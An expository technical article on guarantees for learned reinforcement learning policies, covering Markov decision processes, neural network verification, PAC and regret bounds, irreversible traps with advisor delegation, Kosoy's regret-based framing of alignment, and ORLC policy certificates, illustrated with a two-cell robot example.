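# Guarantees for one learned policy: regret bounds, policy certificates and formal verification

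## What counts as a guarantee about one learned policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what follows, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward in total. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. In most recent work, the policy is a neural network with too many numbers for anyone to read.

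Before using a learned policy in a car or on a hospital ward, people want to know what that particular policy will do. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call the lack of rigorous guarantees about network-based policies a major barrier to deployment. Many theorems about reinforcement learning concern the training procedure rather than the particular policy it produces. Others do concern that policy, but only on average or only inside a mathematical model of the world, and it takes some care to tell these kinds of theorem apart.

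### Environments, policies and return

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and action), a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action.

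The return is the sum of the rewards along one run, discounted if the model includes discounting. Chance makes a policy's return vary from run to run, so the usual measure of a policy is its expected return, the average over all the runs it could produce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this average the value. A policy's optimality gap is the expected return of the best possible policy minus the policy's own expected return.

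A very small MDP is enough to illustrate most of what follows. A robot has to cross two cells to reach a goal, and it earns a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing otherwise. In each cell it can go slow or fast:

| Action | Advances | Stays put | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Fast | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |

The four states are first cell, second cell, goal and fallen. An episode is one complete run, which ends at the goal or in a fall. There is no discounting. Suppose training produced a policy that goes slow in the first cell and fast in the second.

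We can ask several different questions about the policy. One is how likely the robot is to arrive. With a reward of 1 for arrival and no discounting, that probability is also the expected return, and a short calculation gives it once the table is available. We can also ask how far the policy falls short of the best one, whether the robot can fall at all, and whether every run must end. Another question is what an observer could conclude from watching some runs without ever seeing the table.

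Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with set probabilities. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) starts with "a policy already in hand" and the question of whether it is correct, whereas most reinforcement learning theory starts earlier, with the search for a good policy.

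### Neural networks and the closed loop

The robot's policy fits in a table with two entries. A robot that steers by camera encounters too many states to list in a table, so its policy is usually a neural network. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a network starting from a single layer. A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights A, adds a list of biases b and applies an activation function f, so it computes f(Ax + b). The output of each layer is the input of the next. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

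Small ReLU networks can be perfectly legible. One of Bollig's examples computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first adds x₁ − x₂ whenever x₁ is larger, so the network returns the larger of its two inputs. Bollig then keeps the shape but changes the weights to numbers like 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and it is no longer obvious what the network computes. On the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) it returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, all close to the maximum. But on (−5, −5) none of the three hidden units is active, so the network returns only its final bias, 0.07, when the maximum is −5. More negative inputs can make the error arbitrarily large. Testing a few inputs can miss such errors, which is the basic reason for wanting statements about every input in a region.

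When a network serves as a policy, its inputs encode the state and its outputs typically score the available actions. The chosen action changes the state, and the new state becomes the policy's next input. Engineers call this a closed loop.

A policy is harder to guarantee than a classifier, a network that sorts its inputs into categories, because it runs in a closed loop. Marzari and colleagues stress that a policy's actions influence its later inputs, so there is no fixed distribution of inputs on which to judge it. A classifier of skin lesions, by contrast, has no influence on which patient comes in next. A policy's error can carry the agent into states that were rare in training, where further errors are more likely. Marzari and colleagues add that a policy can be robust at every time step and still violate a safety requirement over a long run, because small deviations compound.

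Repetition alone has a similar effect. Suppose the robot's corridor is a hundred cells long and the robot goes fast in all of them, with a 5% risk of a fall at each decision. Somebody might accept 5% as a limit per decision, but the robot would reach the far end only about 0.6% of the time.

For this reason the survey separates methods that examine single decisions ("step-wise") from methods that examine whole runs ("multi-step"). Its step-wise example is a robot with a laser range finder and an obstacle straight ahead. The policy must not select "forward" for any sensor reading within a small distance of the nominal one. Existing tools for neural networks can check this without a model of the environment. The multi-step counterpart is that a robot starting from any state in a given set never enters a collision state. This is much harder to check because it involves the environment's dynamics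 at every step. Only three of the tools and papers that the survey compares handle whole runs, and there are no standard benchmarks for multi-step methods.

The three main axes of the survey's taxonomy are temporal scope, paradigm and strength of guarantee. On paradigm, formal methods are meant to produce proofs, while probabilistic methods give conclusions that hold with a stated probability or confidence. On strength, a sound verifier never reports a false property as proved, and a complete one always reaches an answer given enough time. Many practical tools are sound but not complete, so they may fail to prove a property, and that failure is not evidence that the policy is unsafe.

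### Where the quantifiers go

Stating what "for every" and "with probability" range over clears up much of the confusion about guarantees. Let J(π, M) be the expected return of policy π in the MDP M, and let J*(M) be the best expected return that any policy achieves in M.

A guarantee about a learning algorithm typically looks like this:

*For every MDP M in some class, with probability at least 1 − δ over training runs in M, the algorithm outputs a policy π with J\*(M) − J(π, M) ≤ ε.*

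This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, in the version that Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson study in *Beyond No Regret* (2021). "For every" refers to environments, while the probability is over randomness in training, such as which states the agent happened to visit. The policy π depends on that randomness, so another run could produce a different policy. If δ is 0.05, at least 95% of training runs produce a policy that meets the bound, but the theorem gives no way to tell which runs fail.

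The 95% is fixed before training, so it does not reflect how the learned policy performs. The owner of one policy may still treat it as confidence in that policy, much as people do with confidence intervals, and this has some value. But if the robot falls in each of its first ten trials, no sensible person would go on trusting the policy, even though the theorem is still true and its 95% is unchanged. Regret bounds have a related limitation. They limit the sum of the optimality gaps of all the policies played during learning but, as Dann, Li and colleagues note in *Policy Certificates* (2019), do not reveal in which episodes the gap was small.

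A guarantee about one policy on average names the policy:

*For this policy π and this MDP M, J(π, M) ≥ c.*

A common variant replaces the return with a property of the run, guaranteeing, for example, that a run of π in M reaches the goal with probability at least p. This probability weights each run by how often π produces it, so a state that the policy rarely reaches has little effect on the probability, however bad the action there.

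If the transition probabilities are unknown, such a bound has to come from test runs, which introduce a second probability. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds of this type by running an already trained policy for a number of evaluation episodes. Each bound has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ over the evaluation data, the expected performance of this policy is at least some value". Here δ measures the risk that the evaluation data were misleading, whereas in a PAC bound the same symbol measures the risk that training went badly.

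A guarantee over a set of states leaves averages behind:

*For every state s in a set X, π(s) is not an unsafe action.*

or, for whole runs,

*For every initial state s in a set I, every run of π from s satisfies the property φ.*

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole-run version of a guarantee as a common frame for the methods it surveys. A single bad state refutes such a guarantee, however rarely that state occurs. Checking the guarantee therefore means searching for a counterexample, and a proof shows that none exists.

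For the robot, "no run ends in a fall" is false because both actions carry some risk of falling. "Every run comes to an end" is also false, because the robot could go slow in the first cell at every step and never leave it. The probability of that is zero, so "with probability 1, the run ends at the goal or in a fall" is true. Claims like this, which hold almost surely but not for every conceivable run, are common in the verification of random systems.

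A proof that every run from a starting state satisfies φ also shows that the probability of satisfying φ from that state is 1. The converse does not hold. A theorem about a learning algorithm proves neither kind of claim about a particular policy it produced, unless the theorem holds for every possible outcome of training.

### Relative to what

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. The output is yes or no, and a "no" usually comes with an execution that violates the property. Here the system is the policy, and the property is the specification. The claim "this policy is safe" identifies the system but not the environment model or the exact property, so it can't be proved until both are specified.

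In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) writes the same relation as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that the model M satisfies the property P in environment E. For machine-learned components, Wing proposes D, M ⊨ P, where D is the data on which the component has to operate, including unseen data. Requiring P to hold for all data distributions is too strict, because nobody expects a network to work on arbitrary data. If the claim covers only some distributions, somebody has to specify them, and we need a reason to trust that specification more than the assumptions that went into building M. Wing suggests checking D by separate statistical means, or starting from a description simple enough to inspect by hand and refining it. Both seem sensible, but the guarantee still depends on how D is specified.

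In the robot example, the environment model is the table of probabilities. If someone mops the floor and the risk of falling at speed rises to 0.15, every theorem about the table remains correct but no longer applies to that floor. The specification can also fail to capture what the owner wants. A run in which the robot spends forty steps in the first cell before reaching the goal still satisfies "Reach the goal without falling", but the owner may have cared about time.

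For real systems, both inputs, the environment model and the specification, are hard to write down. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. The traditional remedy, a deliberately over-inclusive model, would produce too many false alarms to be useful. As for the specification, Bollig remarks that anyone who could define mathematically which pictures show a dog would probably not need a network to recognise dogs. Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. For example, "the car keeps a minimum distance from every object" is easy to state and doesn't refer to the network.

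When there is no model of the environment and one can only sample runs, Akshay and colleagues point out that successful runs cannot exclude one that violates the specification. For example, each of the robot's slow steps has a one in a hundred chance of ending in a fall, so it will get through a hundred slow steps in a row without falling more than a third of the time. One can estimate a model from the samples and prove something about that model, but the proof may not hold for the true one.

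### Terms that look alike

Two pairs of terms in this literature look like synonyms but have different meanings. In an instance-specific guarantee, the instance is the particular policy that training produced. The guarantee does not cover the different policy that a second training run with another random seed would usually produce. In an instance-dependent bound, the instance is the environment. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contrasts worst-case bounds, which hold over all MDPs and typically grow with the square root of the number of episodes, with bounds that depend on how clearly the best action in each state beats the others. When the margin is wide, the problem is easier and the bound is smaller. For the robot, this is the margin between slow and fast in each cell. Such a bound may be much tighter than the worst-case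 one, but it is still a statement about the algorithm, not about the robot's slow-then-fast policy.

"Certificate" is more confusing, because it has two meanings. A policy certificate, in the sense of Dann and colleagues, is a number or an interval that a learning algorithm issues before each episode. It bounds either the expected return of the policy about to run (which they call the return) or the policy's optimality gap. For the robot, it might be the interval from 0.85 to 0.97. A certificate function is a function on states whose values satisfy inequalities that together prove a property of the closed loop. For the robot, it would assign one number to each of the four states, and the proof would depend on how those numbers change, or change on average, from one step to the next. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (2025) uses "certificate" in this second sense and trains a neural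 network to represent the function.

The word "certificate" has other uses. The "risk certificates" of Tasdighi and colleagues are statistical bounds on a policy that has stopped learning. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a "proof certificate" is an auditable proof that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a model of the world. Readers who see the term "certified policy" should probably first check whether the certificate is a number, a function or a proof.

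## Regret and PAC bounds on the learning algorithm

Suppose the robot in the two-cell corridor does not know the table of probabilities and has to learn by crossing. It follows a policy πₖ in episode k, observes what happens, and then revises the policy. Let Δₖ be the optimality gap of πₖ. The policy that goes slow and then fast has a gap of about 0.037, because it arrives with probability 0.938, while the best policy, slow in both cells, arrives with probability 0.975. Regret and PAC bounds apply to the whole sequence of gaps that a learning algorithm produces.

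### What the bounds promise

Regret after K episodes is the sum R(K) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts H steps, no gap exceeds H, so regret never exceeds HK (*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, 2026). A regret bound is useful if it grows more slowly than K ("sublinear"), because then the average gap R(K)/K tends to zero. Theorists call an algorithm with this property "no-regret", although its total regret usually keeps growing.

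A PAC bound counts bad episodes instead of adding up gaps. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, let N(ε) be the number of episodes, over an endless run of learning, in which the gap exceeds ε. An algorithm is PAC for a given ε and δ if

*with probability at least 1 − δ, N(ε) ≤ F,*

where F is a polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, the episode length H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). This is a close relative of the version in which the algorithm outputs a single policy, since many PAC algorithms stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best.

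PAC and regret bounds each permit behaviour that the other rules out. A PAC algorithm may stay ε/2 worse than optimal forever, while an algorithm with optimal regret may play the worst possible policy infinitely often, as long as it does so less and less frequently. Dann and colleagues observe that in drug treatment, a few severe complications can produce the same regret as many minor side effects.

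They also prove that no algorithm can combine sublinear expected regret with a finite PAC bound for small ε, even in the class of two-armed bandits (one-step problems with two actions of unknown average reward). A PAC learner must eventually stop trying the action that looks worse. There is a small probability that this action is actually the better one and looked worse by chance, in which case the learner loses reward in every later episode. Averaged over training runs, its regret therefore grows in proportion to K.

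Uniform-PAC, the proposed replacement, requires that with probability at least 1 − δ the count N(ε) stays below its polynomial limit for every ε at once. When this happens, the gaps converge to zero and the regret is of order √K. The theorem about bandits still holds, because the regret in the remaining fraction δ of training runs can be large enough to raise the average substantially.

### How optimism produces them

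Many algorithms with such bounds follow the principle of optimism under uncertainty. For every state and action, the learner records the number of tries n, the average reward and the frequency of each next state. Working backwards from the last step to the first, it uses these statistics to estimate each action's value and adds a bonus of order 1/√n, large enough that, with high probability, the estimate never falls below the true value. It then plays the action with the highest estimate.

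In UBEV, the algorithm of Dann and colleagues, the basic bonus after n tries is √((2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ))/n). For a robot with four states, two actions, ten steps per episode and δ = 0.05, the bonus is about 0.36 after 100 tries and 0.038 after 10,000. The robot's two actions differ in value by about 0.037, so it would need thousands of tries before the bonuses were small enough to tell the actions apart.

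The regret bound comes from bounding the sum of the bonuses. If the bonuses are large enough, the optimistic value of the chosen policy is at least the true value of the best policy. The gap between the best policy's true value and the chosen policy's true value is therefore at most the difference between the chosen policy's optimistic and true values, which comes from the bonuses along its path. So a large gap requires actions that the learner has rarely tried, and trying them shrinks their bonuses. Over n tries of one action in one state, the bonuses add up to about 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is less than 2√n. If K tries are spread over SA pairs of state and action, this bound is largest when the spread is even, so the total is less than 2√(SAK).

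UBEV's regret after K episodes is of order H²(√(SAK) + S³A²), up to logarithmic factors. People usually quote only the first term because it eventually dominates. With 10 states and 4 actions, though, the second term is larger for the first 6.4 million episodes.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the best possible PAC rate as SAH³/ε² episodes, again up to logarithms, when transition probabilities may differ from step to step. If they are the same at every step, the rate falls to SAH²/ε², which the ORLC algorithm achieves, according to Stanford AI Lab. Under the first rate, a problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a tolerated gap of 1 (out of a maximum return of 20) requires about 320,000 episodes. If each of the 2⁶⁴ possible images from an 8-by-8-pixel black-and-white camera counts as a state, the rate requires more episodes than any training run could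 provide.

### From a sum to one policy

Suppose an algorithm has regret of 400 over 10,000 episodes, with returns between 0 and 1. The robot could have almost the same regret, about 370, by going slow and then fast in every episode. But 9,600 perfect episodes and 400 total failures also give a regret of 400, and the latest policy may be among the failures. The bound does not guarantee that the last policy is better than the earlier ones, and an optimistic algorithm may still be exploring in the last episode.

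A simple fix is to choose one of the 10,000 policies uniformly at random. Its expected gap is 400/10,000 = 0.04. Gaps are never negative, so by Markov's inequality the probability that the gap exceeds a given level is at most its expected value divided by that level. The probability of a gap above 0.4 is therefore at most 0.04/0.4, or 10%. Drawing the episode number before training starts avoids storing 10,000 networks, since only that episode's policy has to be kept.

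This guarantee applies to the output of the procedure, but lowering the failure probability takes many more episodes. To reduce the 10% to 1% at the same level of 0.4, the average gap has to fall to 0.004. If regret grows with √K, the average gap shrinks with 1/√K, so this takes a hundred times as many episodes. A direct PAC bound depends on the failure probability δ only through its logarithm. The 10% also applies to the random draw, not to the particular policy the owner ends up with, which is why some algorithms issue a separate bound before each episode.

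### Wide margins and structural assumptions

Gap-dependent bounds, such as those of Chen and colleagues, improve on the √K rate when the best actions are clearly better than the others. If the best action in a state beats another by a margin g, the learner needs on the order of (log K)/g² tries to detect the difference. Each try adds g to the regret, for a total on the order of (log K)/g. The bounds sum terms of roughly this form, so they grow with log K. If the robot's margin were 0.37 instead of 0.037, its contribution to the bound would be ten times smaller.

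These bounds explain why learning often goes better than worst-case theory predicts. They are less useful to the owner of a policy, because computing them requires knowing the margins, and anyone who knows the margins already knows the best action in every state.

Structural assumptions can remove a bound's dependence on the number of states, S. In a linear MDP, rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features of the state and action. Steier reports a PAC rate of d³H⁴/ε² for this case, so a problem with infinitely many states can be learnable if, for example, 20 such features describe it.

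More general results assume Bellman completeness. Take a candidate value function and compute its one-step backup: the immediate reward plus the value that the candidate assigns, on average, to the next state when the best-looking action follows. A class of functions is Bellman complete if the backup of every function in the class also lies in the class. Learners need something of this kind because they fit the values at one step to targets computed from the fitted values at the next. If the targets fall outside the class, every fit adds an error, and the errors accumulate over the episode. (Learning from a fixed dataset also requires that the data cover the states that matter.)

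Steier calls completeness "rarely checkable in practice". For deep networks, checking it is hard because the backup depends on the true transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't have, and because the condition concerns every setting of the weights, not just the one that training found. The linear theory doesn't fit deep networks either, since it assumes features that are fixed and known in advance, while a network changes its features as it learns. Steier warns that applying linear bounds to arbitrary network features can produce misleading confidence, and suggests fitting value functions to data from a random policy to see whether the errors on held-out data grow with the length of the episode. Growing errors are evidence against the assumption, but small errors do not establish it, because a random policy may never reach the states that a skilled one visits often.

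### Mistakes that cannot be undone

So far, someone has reset the robot after every fall. Without such resets, low regret can be impossible. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two environments. In the first, action *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action *b* leads to a state that gives 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. The learner can find out which environment it is in only by acting, and a wrong first move is irreversible. If it starts with *a* with probability p, it ruins itself with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so any algorithm has expected regret of at least T/2 over T steps in at least one of the environments.

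A state like this is a trap. Most regret bounds rule out traps by assuming resets or that the agent can always get back to where it was. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a subtler approach, which compares the agent at each moment with the best it could still do. Under that definition, an agent in a trap counts as optimal, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. Kosoy adds that algorithms built to achieve low regret in this sense over sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

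The remaining options are prior knowledge and advice. In Kosoy's scheme, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, one of which is true. It periodically draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it, but delegates whenever it cannot be sure that the next action is safe. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take an optimal action with at least some small probability. Under these conditions, if the agent's effective horizon is 1/α steps, regret grows as (1/α)^(3/4) and the number of delegations as (1/α)^(1/4). For a horizon of 10,000 steps, these powers are 1,000 and 10.

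The regret bound also contains a factor of N^1.5. If we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1, the bound for 1,000 hypotheses is vacuous until the horizon exceeds 10¹⁸ steps. The result is best read as a proof that such a guarantee is possible at all.

With realistic constants, such a bound would give a much stronger guarantee than its episodic counterpart. Suppose a trap adds 1 to the regret at every step for the rest of the run. Falling into it during the first half of 10,000 steps then adds at least 5,000, so if the expected regret is at most 400, the probability of falling in during that half is at most 8%. If resets limit the regret from each disaster to 1, the same bound permits 400 disasters.

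Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, seek to make the total probability of catastrophe fall to zero as the run gets longer. They first prove that in general an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. However, both the regret and the rate of questions go to zero if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary, catastrophe-free setting, and if what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones.

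The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to high reward in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. It measures regret against the mentor, who need not be optimal. Regret grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the dimension of the space in which the agent judges similarity. With ten dimensions the exponent is 21/22, and halving the average regret takes about four million times as many steps.

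### Environments that change during learning

When the environment changes, regret has two natural standards of comparison. Static regret compares the learner with the best single policy in hindsight. Dynamic regret compares the learner in each episode with the best policy for that episode's environment.

Dynamic regret can be much larger than static regret. Suppose a fair coin toss before each of K episodes decides which of two actions gives reward 1 and which gives 0. A learner that guesses collects a total reward of about K/2. Static regret is only of order √K, because the best fixed action does hardly better. A comparator that takes the rewarded action in every episode collects K, so dynamic regret is about K/2, and no learner can improve on that.

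Bounds on dynamic regret therefore have to limit how much the environment changes. If it changes L times over K episodes, at known moments, the learner can start afresh each time and incur regret of about √(K/L) per stretch, or √(KL) in total. Ten changes in 10,000 episodes raise the total from 100 to about 316. If changes arrive at a constant rate, L and the bound both grow in proportion to K, so the bound no longer guarantees that regret per episode falls. In practice the learner may also have to detect the changes. *Dynamic Regret in Time-varying MDPs with Intermittent Information* (2026) studies the harder case in which information arrives only intermittently.

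Static regret bounds allow much larger changes, provided that they affect only the rewards. *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2026) proves a bound of order √(H³K log A) when the transition probabilities are known, an adversary picks new rewards for each episode, and the agent sees the whole reward function after every episode. Adversarial transitions are harder to handle. The bound in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) includes the number of actions raised to a power that grows with the adversarial part of the dynamics.

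### Kosoy's proposal to state alignment as a regret bound

Vanessa Kosoy, who leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, wants to use bounds of this kind for the far more ambitious goal of aligning AI systems, which roughly means making them pursue what their users want. If a utility function captures what users want, an upper bound on regret limits how much of that utility the system can fail to deliver. The hard part is finding a learning method, perhaps one that uses an advisor, for which such a bound holds even though nobody can write the function down. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a 2023 overview, Kosoy expects a proof to reduce the problem to "becoming confident in the assumptions of the model", not to provide certainty.

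Traps are one obstacle to a general bound, and the password game is another. In this game, an agent gets no reward until it types the right string of bits. A 20-bit password takes only about 20 bits to describe, but finding it can take about a million attempts. So even if every mistake is reversible, no general bound can grow only modestly with the complexity of the environment's description.

The obstacle that has received the most work is that ordinary regret bounds assume one of the learner's hypotheses is true. In practice none is, because the world contains people, other AI systems and the learner's own computer, and no program can model all of that exactly. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism addresses this by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Formally, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, and the environment may pick any member of the set at any moment,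 even in response to the agent's earlier actions.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) defines regret using the value the agent can secure, which is the highest expected return that any policy guarantees in the worst case the hypothesis allows. Regret is K times this value minus what the agent earns. Suppose the robot knows only that the risk of a fall when going fast is between 0 and 0.15 and may change at any step. Going slow secures 0.975, so a robot that always goes slow has no regret, even on a dry day when going fast would never fail. If the robot also has a narrower hypothesis that the risk never exceeds 0.005, and this hypothesis is also true, going fast secures 0.990, and the robot must learn this to have low regret.

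Their algorithm forms its beliefs by running a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that profits when the market's forecasts fall outside its set, and an additional pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. The algorithm then chooses policies by trading off earning reward against gathering information. For finite robust MDPs with total reward bounded by 1 in a suitable sense, the regret bound is of order H√(S³AK), where K is the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew with K^(2/3). At a million episodes, √K is 1,000 and K^(2/3) is 10,000. For a one-step problem with linear structure, the new bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class, while the bound in Kosoy (2025), *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, grew with the square of the dimension. *New Paper*, the post announcing the results, says that the bounds are less tight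 than those of the classical theory.

This is progress on learning when the environment is outside the hypotheses, but the environment must still obey at least one of the constraints on the list, which is a weaker form of the assumption that one hypothesis is true. The guaranteed value may also be low. If the hypotheses allow other people to do almost anything, the best worst-case value can be close to zero, and then nearly any behaviour has low regret. The setting for robust MDPs is episodic, so it doesn't address traps. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy say it is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can reach the √K rate in this setting.

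AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raises broader doubts in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. Byrnes suspects that infra-Bayesian methods may prove intractable and questions the assumption that powerful AI systems will reason in a roughly Bayesian way. Kosoy replies that tractable algorithms exist in simple special cases, and that the bounds are a standard for judging algorithms, however they work internally. That seems a fair answer to the second doubt, but a standard is only useful if someone can show that a given system meets it. Kosoy says in the same exchange that for deep Q-learning, a standard way to train neural network policies, "we can't prove much because we understand deep learning so poorly".

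The guarantee also depends on the advisor recognising traps at every delegated step. A person who avoids traps when working alone may not recognise one in the middle of a plan that a more capable system devised.

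## Policy certificates issued before each episode

Someone who supervises a learning system has to decide, before each episode, whether to let it go ahead. Regret and PAC bounds do not help because they do not identify the bad episodes. Sharp drops in performance are common when an agent starts to explore something new. In *Policy Certificates*, Dann and colleagues propose bounding each policy's performance before it runs. When the bounds are poor, a doctor could take over a patient's treatment, or a company could charge less for an automated service call.

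### The IPOC definition

Before episode k, the algorithm outputs its policy πₖ and two certificates. The return certificate is an interval Iₖ that should contain the expected return of πₖ. The optimality certificate is a number εₖ that should be at least as large as the optimality gap Δₖ. The definition also requires εₖ to be at least the length of Iₖ. This requirement is not restrictive, because any upper bound on the best return also bounds the return of πₖ from above.

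An algorithm has an IPOC bound F (the letters stand for "individual policy certificates") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of these conditions hold:

1. *In every episode, Iₖ contains the expected return of πₖ, and εₖ ≥ Δₖ.*
2. *Either ε₁ + … + ε_K ≤ F(K) for every K (the cumulative version), or, for every threshold ε, at most F(ε) episodes have εₖ > ε (the mistake version).*

F may also depend on δ and on the size of the environment.

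The first condition alone is trivial to meet. If returns lie between 0 and H, an algorithm could announce the interval [0, H] and a gap of at most H before every episode. These certificates would always be correct but uninformative. However, they add up to HK after K episodes, which eventually exceeds any F that grows like √K. In the mistake version, only finitely many certificates may exceed any given threshold, so they must converge to zero. The cumulative version is weaker because wide certificates can keep appearing forever, as long as they become rarer. Both versions also require the policies to improve. An algorithm that kept a mediocre policy and measured its return very precisely would fail, since εₖ can never be smaller than the gap.

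With probability at least 1 − δ, the certificates for all episodes are correct at once. A user can therefore look through ten thousand certificates, pick the most attractive one and still rely on it, which would be a mistake with ten thousand separate 95% intervals. As with a PAC bound, however, the user can't tell which training runs are the unlucky ones in which some certificates are wrong.

### From certificates to regret and PAC bounds

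Each gap is at most its certificate, so the regret, which is the sum of the gaps, is at most the sum of the certificates. A cumulative IPOC bound is therefore also a regret bound of the same size.

It is also much more useful to the owner of one policy. Suppose the certificates over 10,000 episodes add up to 400. Their average is 0.04, so at least one policy has a certified gap of 0.04 or less, and the user knows which one. With a regret bound of 400 and no certificates, the best available procedure in the previous section was to draw a policy at random, with up to a 10% chance that its gap was above 0.4.

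The same argument yields a PAC bound. If F(K) = √(CK) for some constant C, the smallest certificate falls to ε within C/ε² episodes. Since this holds for every ε at once, the user can stop training at any time and keep the policy with the smallest certificate so far. Keeping that policy only works if all episodes take place in the same environment, because a policy with a good certificate for one patient may not suit the next. The mistake version also implies a Uniform-PAC bound, because every episode with a gap above ε has a certificate above ε.

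### How ORLC computes a certificate

ORLC, short for "optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates", works in finite MDPs with rewards between 0 and 1. It adds a pessimistic calculation to the usual optimistic one. Both calculations use an empirical model, which contains the number of tries n, the average reward r̂ and the next-state frequencies P̂ for each state and action.

Before each episode, ORLC works through this model backwards from the last step. Let U and L be the optimistic and pessimistic values of the states at the following step, both zero after the end of the episode. For each action, ORLC computes

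*optimistic value = r̂ + P̂U + ψ,*

*pessimistic value = r̂ + P̂L − ψ,*

where P̂U is the average of U over the next states, weighted by their frequencies, and ψ is a width that shrinks as n grows. It cuts both values off at zero and at the largest return still possible. In each state it then selects the action with the highest optimistic value and stores both values of that action. At the initial state, the two stored values are the ends of the return certificate, and their difference is the optimality certificate.

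A problem with one step and two actions is enough to see what comes out:

| Action | Estimated reward | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.70 ± 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

ORLC plays B because 0.90 is more than 0.85. It certifies a return between 0.50 and 0.90, so the gap is at most 0.40. A user who needs at least 0.70 from the next episode can play A instead.

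Suppose an earlier step has a single action, which has earned no reward and has led to this choice in 90% of its tries and to an end state worth nothing in the rest. If the action's width is 0.05, its optimistic value is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.86 and its pessimistic value is 0.9 × 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.40, so the certified gap grows to 0.46. Each earlier step adds twice its own width to the uncertainty carried back from later steps.

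L has to follow the action ORLC is going to play, because a lower bound on the value of the best policy is not a return certificate. *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (2021) analyses a variant of Q-learning, a method that updates action values directly without building a model. The variant maintains upper and lower bounds on the value of the best policy. In the table, the best return is at least 0.75, since A guarantees that much, but the learner is about to play B and may get 0.50.

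The 0.40 is also larger than necessary. For the gap to reach 0.40, B would have to be worth 0.90 and 0.50 at the same time. If B is worth 0.50, the best return is A's, which is at most 0.85, so the gap can't exceed 0.35. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes "coupled" bounds from "separated" bounds, which subtract a pessimistic value from an optimistic one, as ORLC does. It proves that both cover the true loss and that the coupled bound is never larger.

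The paper also proves that, if the uncertainty about each part of the model is independent of the rest, no policy can have a separated bound below the best optimistic value minus the best pessimistic value. In the table, this lower limit is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, and playing A attains it.

This is a problem for a supervisor who vetoes every wide certificate. Playing A gives the better certificate now but adds no data on B. If A is worth 0.80, its certified gap will approach 0.10 and stay there, because B might still be worth 0.90. Steier recommends collecting more data until a policy's certificate is below the user's tolerance, and only then deploying it. That seems right, but the data must come from somewhere wide certificates are acceptable, such as a simulator or a low-stakes trial.

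### Why the lower bound is hard to prove

The optimistic value must be at least r + PV\*, where r and P are the true reward and transition probabilities and V\* is the value of the best policy from the next step onwards. V\* is unknown, but it doesn't depend on the data the learner saw, so standard inequalities for averages limit how far the estimate P̂V\* can be from PV\*.

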